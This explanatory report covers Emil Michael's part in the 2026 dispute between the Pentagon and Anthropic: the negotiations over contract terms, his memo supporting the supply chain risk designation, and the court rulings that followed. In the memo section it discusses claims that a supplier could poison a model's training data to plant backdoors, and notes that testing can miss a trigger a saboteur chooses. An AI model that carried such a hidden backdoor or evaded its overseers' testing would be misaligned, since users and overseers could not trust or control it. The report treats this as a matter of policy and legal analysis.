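# Emil Michael's role in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

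## Who is Emil Michael, and what did he control at the Pentagon?

In early 2026, the US Department of Defense and Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, disagreed over whether a supplier may limit how the military uses its AI. After talks failed, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. A federal court in California held both measures unlawful that August.

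Emil Michael negotiated for the Pentagon in its dispute with Anthropic. He is Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, which also makes him the department's chief technology officer. Newer official papers call him Under Secretary of War because the Trump administration has used the name Department of War since September 2025. He took office in May 2025, and within eight months he oversaw six of the department's innovation bodies, including the office that had signed Anthropic's contract.

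### Career

Michael has a law degree from Stanford and worked briefly at Goldman Sachs before joining Tellme Networks, a voice-recognition start-up, in 1999. He helped run it until Microsoft bought it in 2007 for roughly $800 million, according to Lazarus (2026), in *Emil Michael, the Silicon Valley exec turned Trump official*. In 2009 he became a White House Fellow, part of a programme that places outsiders on senior officials' staffs, and served as special assistant to Robert Gates, then Secretary of Defense. His official biography, the Department of War's *Emil Michael*, credits him with managing projects in Afghanistan, Iraq and Pakistan and overseeing an effort to cut the department's overhead.

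He returned to industry in 2011, working as chief operating officer of the social media analytics firm Klout and then, from 2013 to 2017, as Uber's chief business officer. At Uber he raised money and struck partnerships, and he has called himself "one of the best deal guys". His official biography credits him with driving more than $20 billion in capital-raising, while Lazarus puts the company's total for those years at nearly $15 billion. While at Uber he also joined the Defense Business Board, which advises the Pentagon on commercial practice. When he was appointed, he was the only member with experience of a tech start-up.

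Trump picked Michael for the Pentagon in December 2024. The Senate confirmed him 54 to 43 on May 14, 2025 (Edwards, *Emil Michael Confirmed as DOD Under Secretary for Research & Engineering*, 2025), and he took office six days later. In his written testimony, he had told senators that the department should make it easier for small and innovative companies to sell to it. He had also argued that the private sector should carry more of the risk of its own failures, according to his office's announcement, *Honorable Emil Michael sworn in as Under Secretary of War* (2025).

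### The office, and how AI came under it

As Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, Michael directs the Pentagon's research, development and prototyping and sets its technology priorities. He also oversees agencies such as DARPA, which funds long-range military research. In *Statement by the Honorable Emil Michael*, Michael (2026) told a House subcommittee that he had cut the department's "critical technology areas" from fourteen to six, with applied AI first on the list. The Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment sets the department's contracting policy, and most buying falls outside Michael's job.

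When Michael arrived, the Pentagon's main AI office, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), did not report to him. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks created it in December 2021 by merging several data and AI units, and she had it report directly to the Deputy Secretary. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) describes that reporting line as a deliberate move to raise the status of AI work.

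Her successor, Stephen Feinberg, ended the arrangement on August 14, 2025, when he ordered the office moved under Michael "effective immediately", according to a notice the CDAO (2025) published six days later. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg orders major shakeup in Pentagon's AI enterprise* reported that he gave Michael's office "authority, direction, and control" of the CDAO, meaning full line authority. Michael's office had 60 days to write an AI strategy for the whole department. Within 120 days, Michael had to recommend who should run Advana and the Maven Smart System, two data-sharing systems widely used at senior levels of the department (Breaking Defense, 2025).

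Some people saw the move as a step down for AI. The Congressional Research Service called it "an effective demotion" and quoted Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the CDAO's main predecessor, as saying that troops would conclude AI was no longer a priority. Andrew Mapes, a CDAO official, argued the opposite in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), saying the change had made AI more prominent and let the office move faster. Mapes was defending his own employer, but the two views are compatible, because the CDAO lost its direct line to the Deputy Secretary while Michael gained an AI portfolio that his post did not include when he took it.

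Hegseth expanded Michael's authority again on January 9, 2026. In a memorandum to senior leaders, *Transforming the Defense Innovation Ecosystem to Accelerate Warfighting Advantage* (Department of War, 2026), he named Michael the department's only chief technology officer, with power to set technical direction throughout it. He replaced three coordinating committees with a single group chaired by Michael. He also placed six bodies in an "innovation ecosystem" that Michael leads: the CDAO, DARPA, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Strategic Capabilities Office, the Test Resource Management Center and the Office of Strategic Capital.

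Michael has more control over some of the six than others. The directors of the Defense Innovation Unit and the Strategic Capabilities Office kept their own legal ties to the Secretary and Deputy Secretary, and Michael supervises them mainly on strategy, budgets and administration. Hegseth made no similar exception for the CDAO. In a speech that month, Hegseth said that Michael would report to him "every day", according to DefenseScoop. By October 2026, Michael also belonged to Trump's "super intelligence" task force, a role outside the Pentagon, according to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*.

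### What he inherited from Anthropic

US defense and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024. The most useful account of the relationship is in the August ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit, because the judge set out the facts that neither side disputed (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

Since March 2025 the Pentagon had been using Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic makes for national security users. According to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025), these models refuse less often than ordinary Claude when given classified material, and are better at handling intelligence documents, cybersecurity data and the languages that matter to national security agencies. The Pentagon got them through other companies' platforms, including that of Palantir, a data-analytics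 contractor that had built Claude into its work on classified networks.

The department's counterintelligence and security agency had also spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. In June 2025, Claude received the highest levels of cloud authorization for unclassified and controlled unclassified work. The restrictions that the Pentagon and Anthropic later disputed were in force throughout.

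On July 14, 2025, the CDAO (2025) then announced direct contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million that the Pentagon had not promised to spend. Anthropic described its contract as a two-year prototype "other transaction" agreement, a type exempt from most ordinary federal procurement rules. The company would build working prototypes, some of them fine-tuned on the department's data. Michael gained control of the CDAO a month after the award. When it was made, Doug Matty ran the office and reported to Feinberg.

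### The usage policy and the two red lines

Anthropic's usage policy, part of its terms, lists what customers may not do with Claude. The version for the Pentagon's platform partners was looser than the commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It had banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare from the start, and these bans are the two red lines.

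The court called the policy "a purely contractual limit", since Anthropic cannot technically enforce it or directly see how the department uses the model. Claude Gov has a monitoring tool that records risk scores for users' prompts, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the tool cannot block anything or change how the model behaves. Separately from the policy, Claude might still refuse a request because of how Anthropic trained it. If an analyst broke the policy and the model complied, Anthropic's remedy would presumably be a complaint about breach of contract, if it found out.

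Just before the rupture, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defined the company's two lines and gave different reasons for them. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, accepted lawful foreign intelligence work but objected to mass domestic surveillance as a matter of democratic principle. His example was records of where Americans go, what they browse and whom they associate with, which the government can already buy without a warrant. These scattered records reveal little individually, but a capable AI system could assemble them into a picture of each person's life across the whole population.

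He objected to using current models in weapons that choose and engage targets with no human involved, because the models are not reliable enough. He accepted partially autonomous weapons such as those in use in Ukraine, and he acknowledged that fully autonomous ones might one day prove critical to national defense. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving the models. This second limit could therefore in principle change as the technology improved, but better models would make the concern behind the first limit more serious.

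### The "all lawful uses" clause

In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for giving its three million military and civilian staff access to commercial AI models. The department told Anthropic it would have to drop every usage restriction, and wanted a clause instead that let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two.

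In Amodei's example, an agency buys Americans' location records in bulk and uses Claude to track people with that data. The usage policy would prohibit this even if every purchase was legal. The Pentagon's clause would allow it for as long as the law did. According to Lazarus, Michael replied that the department would always follow the law and that no private company should dictate the military's options. Both sides accepted the law as a limit on the military's use of Claude, but they disagreed over whether a supplier could add limits where it thought the law had fallen behind.

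Hegseth turned the demand into general policy on January 9, 2026, the day he enlarged Michael's job. In a second memorandum, which the Department of War (2026) issued as its AI strategy, he wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He ordered "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. (The wording varies slightly between documents, but the clause is the same.)

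He gave that task to the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, not to Michael. Under the strategy, Michael was to keep the work moving by reviewing monthly progress on seven flagship AI projects and stepping in when other parts of the department refused to give the CDAO data. He would also set up a "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive any requirement not set by statute.

The Pentagon was already pressing Anthropic to accept the clause in the fall, before Hegseth's January 9 memorandum. After that date, Michael was bargaining under a written order from his superior and could hardly have conceded the point without Hegseth's consent. The order does not explain why Hegseth gave Anthropic only until February 27, since its 180-day period ran until July 8.

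### Who could decide what

Michael was the Pentagon's main negotiator, and Bloomberg Law's *Pentagon Turns to Ex-Uber Executive in Anthropic Feud Over AI* (2026) described him as taking a leading role in the dispute. He and Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract language from December 4, 2025 to March 4, 2026. He could propose wording and advise Hegseth on whether to accept Anthropic's. He also oversaw the CDAO and, through it, the July 2025 agreement.

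Michael could not designate anyone a supply chain risk. 10 U.S.C. 3252 gives that power to the Secretary. Before using it, the Secretary must consult procurement or other relevant officials, find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress. The Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment and the department's Chief Information Officer made the formal recommendation to Hegseth. Michael supplied the four-page memorandum of reasons attached to their recommendation, and Hegseth made the decision.

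Section 3252 lets Hegseth, as Secretary, shut a supplier out of the Pentagon's national security systems, but as the court pointed out, it gives him no say over what other agencies buy. Trump issued the order that applied to the Treasury, the State Department and the rest of the government. He posted it on Truth Social on the afternoon of February 27, a little over an hour before Hegseth announced the designation on X.

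## What happened in the talks between Michael and Anthropic?

Michael and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, negotiated from December 2025 until early March 2026, and the two sides still disagree about what they said to each other. Michael has given his version in interviews and sworn declarations, and Anthropic has given its version through spokespeople and court filings. The two men's emails, which became public in the company's lawsuit on June 30, 2026, settle some of the disputed points. But they don't establish what people said in meetings, and one of Michael's main complaints is about a spoken remark.

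### "25 pages" of restrictions

Michael read the department's AI contracts after taking over the CDAO in August 2025. In an interview with the online magazine Pirate Wires (2026), he recalled thinking, "There's 25 pages of terms and conditions of things I can't do." His example was a ban on using Claude to plan kinetic strikes (attacks with missiles, bombs or other physical force). He set out to renegotiate with all the department's model suppliers to get permission for all lawful uses.

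Michael blamed the terms on Biden officials who had been "asleep at the wheel". Anthropic's partnership with Palantir dates from 2024, when Biden was president, but the CDAO awarded Anthropic a direct contract in July 2025, under Trump, two months after Michael took office. Senator Warren's office wrote in a letter to Hegseth that the department had agreed to both red lines that July.

How much the ban on planning strikes hindered the military is less clear. Michael says that the January 2026 raid in Venezuela involved kinetic strikes and that Palantir, which uses Claude, took part. Yet his March 2 memorandum described the use of Claude that Anthropic had asked about as "clearly permitted" by Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon's prime contractor. This could be consistent with the ban if the Pentagon's direct contract with Anthropic was stricter than the terms for Palantir's platform,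 or if Claude did something in the raid other than plan the strikes.

The GenAI.mil talks were narrower at first. According to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the department widened them later in 2025, demanding that Anthropic allow all lawful uses across every existing and future deployment, and sent partial contract language. Both sides then had more to lose, because the military was already relying on Claude in classified systems under the old terms.

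### The missile question

Michael tested Anthropic's restrictions with hypothetical cases. In one, hundreds of drones descend at night on a base where the troops are asleep. There are too many for people to fight off, but an AI defense system could shoot them down with a laser. Michael told Pirate Wires that Anthropic's team agreed to an exception for this case.

In another scenario, hypersonic missiles are approaching and the military has 90 seconds to act, too little time for a human to respond. Michael says Anthropic conceded that this might be an exception too, but told him to call each time he needed one.

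He and Anthropic's leaders had that exchange on December 4, 2025, and it became public nearly three months later. Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, reported both sides' versions for the news site Semafor. People familiar with the administration said that Amodei had said the Pentagon should check with Anthropic in the middle of an attack, and that Michael was outraged. Sources familiar with Anthropic's view said the company had offered to exempt missile defense from its restrictions. A company spokesman called the accusation "patently false" and said every draft Anthropic proposed would have let its models support missile defense.

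Michael has stood by the story, saying that 20 people in the room heard the remark. He repeated it under oath on March 24, in a declaration for Anthropic's lawsuit, where he stated that the department would have had to call "in real time" for authorization. In August he told it again on the *Ruthless* podcast. The military blogger CDR Salamander (2026) transcribed the passage in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War*. The "call me" remark was still the same, but the 90 seconds had become two minutes. He was imprecise about other details too, saying that he got the AI portfolio six months into the job when it was three.

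Anthropic's drafts cannot disprove a spoken remark, but they are evidence of what the company was asking for, and Michael's case is weaker on that point. In his March 2 memorandum, he wrote that Anthropic had asserted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". When he had to give the basis for this claim in court, he cited the December 4 conversation about an exception to a red line. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operational decisions beyond the usage policy. A company that says to call if you need an exception to one of two bans is asking for much less than a say in operations generally.

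Michael's own account also supports Anthropic on missile defense. He told Pirate Wires that he had raised Golden Dome, a planned shield that would shoot down missiles partly from orbit. Software would have about 90 seconds to tell a warhead from a decoy and choose a weapon. He said Anthropic was amenable to that.

Michael had a better argument that does not depend on who said what on December 4. He said he could not list in advance every exception that a department of three million people might need, or "predict the future". A Pentagon official told Albergotti, "You can't lead tactical ops by exception." Even with an exemption for missile defense, commanders would still face the ban in the next case that nobody had thought of. Anthropic was willing to accept that limitation because it did not think Claude was reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare in general.

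### The January emails

The talks stalled over December, partly because Amodei was ill. Michael wrote to him on January 14 to resume them, according to *Read the Emails Revealing How Anthropic’s Pentagon Relationship Fell Apart* (Ramkumar, Somerville and Esteban, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report on the released correspondence. The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026) quotes him as "hoping that we are closer to engaging with your revised POV". Hegseth had issued his "any lawful use" order five days earlier.

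Amodei replied on January 15 with a detailed explanation of Anthropic's proposed guardrails. He wrote that they were based on the company's knowledge of how its models behave and where they fail, and that he was not second-guessing the department's operational expertise. On surveillance, Anthropic objected that the law had not kept up with AI. It also had a technical concern that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended, so an analyst's narrow and proper request could lead to a much broader search.

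By the end of the talks, Anthropic had given up most of what Michael first complained about and was insisting only on the two red lines. It would also have dropped a rule against planning strikes, provided that humans stayed involved in the strikes. Michael's "25 pages" therefore fairly describes his starting point, at least as he recalls it, but is misleading about what the two sides still disputed in February.

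Amodei also offered, more than once, to help move the department off Claude if it decided that Anthropic was the wrong supplier.

None of this was enough for Michael. He called the guardrails "just not workable" and gave Anthropic "one more chance to align on core principles". He also told Amodei that the department does not distinguish between defensive and offensive weapons. Anthropic's exemption for missile defense relied on that distinction, so it probably would not have satisfied him even if nobody had said "call me".

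The two sides met again in February but still misunderstood each other. Late on Sunday, February 15, Amodei emailed Michael that some of Anthropic's intent "may have gotten lost in the back and forth" over legal wording. Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026) published the email.

### The Venezuela raid

Michael dates the real break to a different episode. In January 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in an operation that used Palantir's software, which included Claude. Later, someone at Anthropic asked Palantir about Claude's role. Michael and Albergotti both say that the question alarmed a senior Palantir executive, who reported it to the Pentagon.

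Michael calls this the "trigger point" of the talks. He says a senior Anthropic executive was trying to get classified information. He says the executive was also threatening that Anthropic might declare a breach of its terms if it disliked how the military had used Claude, then pull the software or add a guardrail that could stop an operation with lives at stake. Anthropic called this account "false". A spokesperson said the company had raised no concerns with any industry partner outside routine technical discussions.

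Michael's account of the conversation came from Palantir, and he described the threat as something Anthropic was "implying". In a declaration of March 17, he stated that the executive had questioned the propriety of the use. The court does not name the operation but describes the same kind of exchange with a software vendor. It found that the record did not show what the question was about. The executive might have doubted Claude's ability to do the job, questioned the morality or legality of the operation, or had some other concern. Michael identified nothing that Anthropic had done to stop the use. Neither side disputes that Amodei told the department, before Trump and Hegseth acted on February 27, that Anthropic had no objection to the use.

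So the evidence for a threat is thin, though the Pentagon had reason to worry. At the time, Claude was one of the few AI models available for classified work. In *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*, Ma (2026) reported Michael's recollection of the moment defense leaders realized how indispensable Anthropic had become and saw the risk of losing it. The court found that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is deployed, so the company could not have switched Claude off in the middle of a raid, but it could have stopped supplying new models. A department with a single supplier for such work might reasonably take a question as a warning, even if it would have ignored the same question had it had several suppliers.

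The raid can explain why attitudes hardened, but the talks were in trouble for other reasons. Michael and Anthropic had argued over the missile case in early December, before the raid, and Hegseth's January 9 order would have forced them to confront the red lines anyway. In his January 14 email, Michael still looked forward to an agreement, although it is unclear whether he had heard about the Palantir exchange by then.

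### February: threats and leaks

The dispute reached the press in January and intensified in February. Michael accuses Anthropic of leaking the negotiations to recruit researchers from OpenAI and win over consumers who dislike Trump. He found it suspicious that the coverage repeatedly focused on autonomous weapons and surveillance when the talks had covered many other topics, and he came to see it as "an info op".

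Anthropic did argue its case in public. Amodei published a long essay in January that called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies, and he gave the New York Times an interview on the subject on February 12. But the coverage can be explained without a campaign, because those two uses were what the sides could not agree on. Government officials were also briefing reporters. A senior administration official was the source for Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), which appeared on the same Sunday that Amodei wrote to Michael about lost intent. Both men complained about "noise" in their emails, and Amodei objected to public statements by "senior administration officials".

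The next day an unnamed Pentagon source told Axios that the department was close to cutting ties with Anthropic and naming it a supply chain risk. "We are going to make sure they pay a price," the source said, in a statement Anthropic later quoted in its complaint. The company says no official had raised a supply chain concern with it before that threat. Reporters also linked the dispute to the raid in Venezuela. *Trump team livid about Dario Amodei’s principled stand* (Gioino, 2026) described the $200 million contract as uncertain after Anthropic reportedly raised concerns about the raid.

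The Pentagon was also finding alternatives to Claude. OpenAI had announced in early February that it would join GenAI.mil, and Hegseth had said that xAI's Grok would too, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). That weakened Anthropic's bargaining position on unclassified work, but at first it did little to reduce the department's dependence on Claude in classified systems.

### The ultimatum

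Hegseth met Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, on February 24. According to a sworn declaration Heck later gave, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He said nothing about Anthropic's models being unsafe or open to sabotage. He said the department had other vendors, which had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. An anonymous source told the Associated Press that the meeting's tone was cordial but that Amodei had not moved on the two red lines. Amodei again told Hegseth that Claude could be used to automate missile defense, according to Albergotti.

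Hegseth closed by giving Anthropic until about 5 p.m. on Friday, February 27, to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and other agencies. Or he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by invoking the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense requires. *Dario Amodei says he ‘cannot in good conscience’ bow to Pentagon’s demands* (Toropin and O'Brien, 2026) reported that Amodei called the threats "inherently contradictory", since Hegseth was treating Claude as a danger to national security in one and as essential to it in the other.

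On the podcast in August, Michael remembered Hegseth giving the company "a week to work it out". It had three days.

### The last draft and the refusal

The two sides kept exchanging contract language. In one of the released emails, Amodei told Michael that the Pentagon's draft seemed to "completely remove our redlines" and reminded him that US law permits some domestic surveillance. The Next Web dates the email to the day before Hegseth designated the company, which would be February 26 if the outlet was counting from his post on X.

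Michael thought the surveillance issue was a "red herring". He told Pirate Wires that the department was not the FBI and did not want to intrude on people's privacy. But the magazine also reported that the department uses commercially obtained data to build better intelligence profiles, and the analysis of purchased data about Americans was what worried Amodei. If Michael was right about the department's intentions, a written ban on mass surveillance would have barely restricted it in practice. He objected on principle because he wanted the government to have the final say, a person familiar with the discussions told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

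On February 26, Amodei publicly refused the department's terms, saying he could not "in good conscience" agree to them. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He wrote that the company strongly preferred to keep serving the military with the two safeguards in place, and that if the department dropped Anthropic, he would help it move to another provider without disrupting operations. Michael responded by calling him a liar with a "God complex", Fortune (2026) reported before the deadline passed.

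On the podcast, Michael said that Anthropic announced that Thursday that it was "pulling out", and that it compared Trump to a dictator and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to Hitler. In his public statement, Amodei made no such comparisons and asked to stay. Michael may have been referring to private remarks, or to an internal memo in which Amodei harshly criticized the Pentagon and OpenAI. Amodei sent the memo to his staff on February 27, hours after the Pentagon had said it would sever ties, and it did not become public until March 4.

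Trump posted his order at 3:47 p.m. on February 27, more than an hour before Anthropic's deadline, and Hegseth followed at 5:14. Michael and Amodei kept trading drafts until March 4, when Michael wrote that they were "very close".

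## What part did Michael play in designating Anthropic a supply chain risk?

Michael wrote the case for designating Anthropic a supply chain risk after Hegseth had announced the designation. His four-page memorandum is dated March 2, 2026, the first business day after Hegseth's post on X. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the memorandum was the only analysis behind the decision. Two days after writing it, Michael was still emailing Amodei about a new contract. Lin struck down the designation in August, but in September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a second one, which Hegseth had made under a different law.

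### From the posts to the letters

In his post on Friday, February 27, Trump gave the Pentagon six months to phase out Anthropic's technology. Hegseth posted that afternoon too, and went beyond the designation by barring every military contractor from doing any business with the company. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed him to do that. The earliest document the government has produced to support the designation is a preliminary due-diligence report a vendor prepared on February 26. Lin found no evidence in it of the dangers the department later cited.

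Michael's memo followed on Monday, March 2. Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. Anthropic received two letters from him on March 4, one for each statute. The letter under 10 U.S.C. 3252 did not give the facts behind the decision. Anthropic first saw Michael's memo about two weeks later, when the government filed it in court.

Michael emailed Amodei on the morning of March 4, thanking him for a quick draft. He said he had reviewed it with the department's attorneys and wrote, "I think we are very close here." He appears to have attached new contract language, which he hoped would work because he was "running out of time". The talks went no further. Amodei said in a public statement on March 5 that recent conversations had been productive, but by the next day Michael had posted on X that the department had no active negotiation with Anthropic. The company sued in California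 and in Washington on March 9.

A leaked memo from Amodei to his staff may have helped end the talks. The Information published it on March 4. In it, he called the safeguards in OpenAI's new deal with the Pentagon "safety theater" and much of what OpenAI and the department were saying about the deal "straight up lies". He also wrote that the department disfavored Anthropic because the company had not supported Trump, had supported AI regulation and had held to its red lines. Michael later cited the article in a sworn declaration. The article cannot have been a reason for the designation, because Hegseth signed the designation the day before the article appeared, and Lin found no sign that the government knew of the memo by then.

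### The legal test

Congress wrote section 3252 because it feared that foreign-made components would leave military networks open to attack. The statute defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert the system in order to spy on, disrupt or degrade it. In its 2012 instructions, the department described the threat as coming from foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements". The department had never applied the label to an American company before Anthropic.

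To use section 3252 against Anthropic, the Pentagon therefore needed grounds to think that the company might act as an adversary and subvert a military system, not just that it was a difficult supplier.

### The memo's argument

Michael said the risk had grown in stages during the negotiations, from "a potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" to an "unacceptable national security threat".

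Michael first argued that Anthropic's contract terms met the statutory definition of a supply chain risk. By insisting on terms stricter than the law, he wrote, Anthropic "seeks to grant itself an operational veto". The terms did constrain the department, since a commander could not properly use Claude for a lawful task that Anthropic had ruled out. But Anthropic had stated its limits openly and put them in a contract, and Lin read the statute as aimed at "covert acts or hacks". The military had also used and praised Claude under those limits for about two years.

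Michael then wrote that the risk had grown when Anthropic claimed an approval role in the operational chain. He cited the disputed "call me" remark of December 4 as evidence. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan countered under oath that the company had never sought to dictate how the government conducts its missions. Anthropic also offered sworn evidence that it had proposed contract language disclaiming any such authority.

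Michael's most alarming claim was that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it felt that someone had crossed its red lines. He did not explain how. Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, explained in detail why the company could not. Anthropic hands a finished model to the department or to a prime contractor. Cloud providers and the department test the model before approving it, and contractors then run it on classified systems with no connection to outside networks. Anthropic has no access to the model after that, and the government never offered evidence that it did.

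Ramasamy's account also refuted Michael's warning about "drift", meaning that Claude could "degrade as new data is introduced" by Anthropic. A deployed Claude model does not change on its own, and Anthropic cannot patch it as a company patches ordinary software. To change how Claude behaves, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the department can test and then accept or refuse.

Michael's warning about backdoors was harder to answer. He wrote that the department would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party", with hidden biases or backdoors that someone at Anthropic might have created by poisoning the training data. A developer could do this before delivery and would need no access afterwards. Lin pointed out that the department tests each model on prompts that imitate its real work, and that the government had offered no evidence that these tests would miss tampering.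 Her finding about the evidence is fair, but the tests are less reassuring from an engineering standpoint, because testers learn only how a model responds to the prompts they try, and a saboteur would choose a trigger they were unlikely to try.

But that danger exists with every AI supplier, and the government conceded in court that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other company's "black box" model. Any special risk therefore had to come from Anthropic's intentions, and Michael relied heavily on its public conduct as evidence of them. He wrote that Anthropic had "opted to publicly spat" with the department, used the negotiations for its own public relations and behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He added that its leadership had questioned the use of Claude during active operations, a reference to the exchange with Palantir.

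These passages hurt the government's case more than they helped it, because Lin treated them as direct evidence that the department was punishing Anthropic for its speech. The private record did not support the charge of hostility. Anthropic's head of policy swore that the negotiations had stayed "cordial and amicable", and Michael did not dispute this in either declaration.

### Two declarations, one week apart

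Michael defended the memo under oath on March 17, while the government was opposing a preliminary injunction. He said Anthropic's leaders were "reasonably likely" to alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation, and warned of grave consequences if they did so during one. Anthropic replied on March 20 with Ramasamy's explanation of why it could not do either.

In his second declaration, dated March 24, Michael no longer made the claim. He did not dispute what Ramasamy had said about deployed models, and wrote only about the risk that Anthropic might alter future versions of Claude before delivering them. At a hearing that afternoon, a government lawyer said he knew of no information that Anthropic could change its products without the department's consent, and that the department was conducting an audit to find out. By August, the government had not claimed that the audit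 had found any wrongdoing.

The government's lawyers then argued that the threat came from updates, which they said could allow "model poisoning". They told Lin that real-time access to deployed models was "not DoW's true concern". She took the change in argument as a sign that the stated reasons were a pretext.

Michael had touched on the worry about updates in the memo, where he mentioned that a supplier might slip in an unapproved modification. The two officials who made the formal recommendation had also based it on Anthropic's need to keep updating its product. So Michael was falling back on a lesser argument he already had. But his main argument had been the shutdown, and he dropped it within a week of Anthropic's first chance to answer it.

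The remaining argument, that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future model, also fits badly with how the department behaved. Signing an "all lawful uses" clause would not have prevented such tampering. Yet Hegseth offered on February 24 to drop the threat of designation if Anthropic signed, and Michael was still working on a contract after he had written the memo.

### The negotiator as risk assessor

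Under Pentagon regulations, the officials who recommend a designation must rely on a risk assessment by the Under Secretary of Defense for Intelligence. They relied on Michael's assessment instead. In his March 17 declaration, he said that the department had reorganized several times in 2025 and that his office had taken over supply chain risk assessments for AI because of its "institutional and subject matter expertise."

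He had some grounds for saying so, because his office by then oversaw the CDAO and probably knew more about AI models than the intelligence staff did. But he did not say that the Under Secretary for Intelligence was unavailable or that anyone had amended the regulation. Lin held that the department had broken its own rules and rejected the government's argument that the error was harmless.

Michael had spent three months trying to get Anthropic to accept a contract clause, and he was still trying when he assessed the company. Much of his evidence of danger was Anthropic's conduct in that negotiation. It had refused his terms, proposed exceptions he disliked and argued its case in public. An intelligence official with no stake in the contract might have judged those acts differently. Such an official might also have asked Anthropic whether it could access a model after it was deployed. That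 was the first thing to establish, and Lin noted that the company could readily have cleared it up.

Although the statute requires the department to address less restrictive measures, Michael's memo also did not discuss any, such as ending the contract. Amodei had offered to help move the department to another supplier. In his March 17 declaration, Michael stated that the department had considered less restrictive means, but neither the declaration nor Hegseth's letters to Congress included details.

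### Lin's two rulings

Lin granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction on March 26, finding that the designation was probably unlawful and probably retaliation for the company's speech. She wrote that Michael had not explained why he believed Anthropic had "privileged access" to Claude after delivery. The forum post *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling* reproduces her opinion.

She made both findings final on August 27, when she set aside the designation under section 3252. By then she also had Michael's "very close" email of March 4, which the government had left out of the administrative record. She admitted it as evidence of pretext and called it "wholly inconsistent" with his finding two days earlier that Anthropic was a hostile company and an unacceptable threat. She said she would have reached the same result without the email.

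The government's lawyers drew the opposite conclusion from the email. They argued that the department would not have kept negotiating after Anthropic went public if the designation had really been about speech. Lin thought the record showed Michael pursuing a deal in private while his superiors punished the company in public. Her reading explains the dates better, but it makes Michael's position awkward because he was involved in both efforts.

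Neither of Lin's rulings required the Pentagon to use Claude. She wrote in March that everyone, including Anthropic, agreed that the department could drop Claude and find a supplier willing to accept all lawful uses. Her August judgment left the department free to end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means. Anthropic took the same position in its appeal over the second designation, writing in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) that it had "never challenged that fundamental prerogative".

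### The government's defense and the D.C. Circuit

The government defended the designation by arguing that it could not trust Anthropic. Its lawyers said that predicting supply chain risk is a matter of military expertise, to which judges should defer. They argued that a supplier that refuses essential terms, questions how the military uses its product and attacks the military in the press gives it reason to fear what the supplier might do next. They also said AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department cannot evaluate them itself as it would hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

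They also said the department would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused without any press coverage. They cited one of Michael's emails as evidence that trust was already an issue in the private talks. Lin read that email as a request that Anthropic trust the department.

Outside the government, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who had filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, defended the designation the day after Lin's judgment. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) wrote that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology.

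The government did better in Washington. The second designation rests on 41 U.S.C. 4713, part of a 2018 law on federal technology purchases, and challenges to it go straight to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. On April 8, three judges there refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case, but agreed to hear it quickly. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reported that they weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the department obtains vital AI "during an active military conflict".

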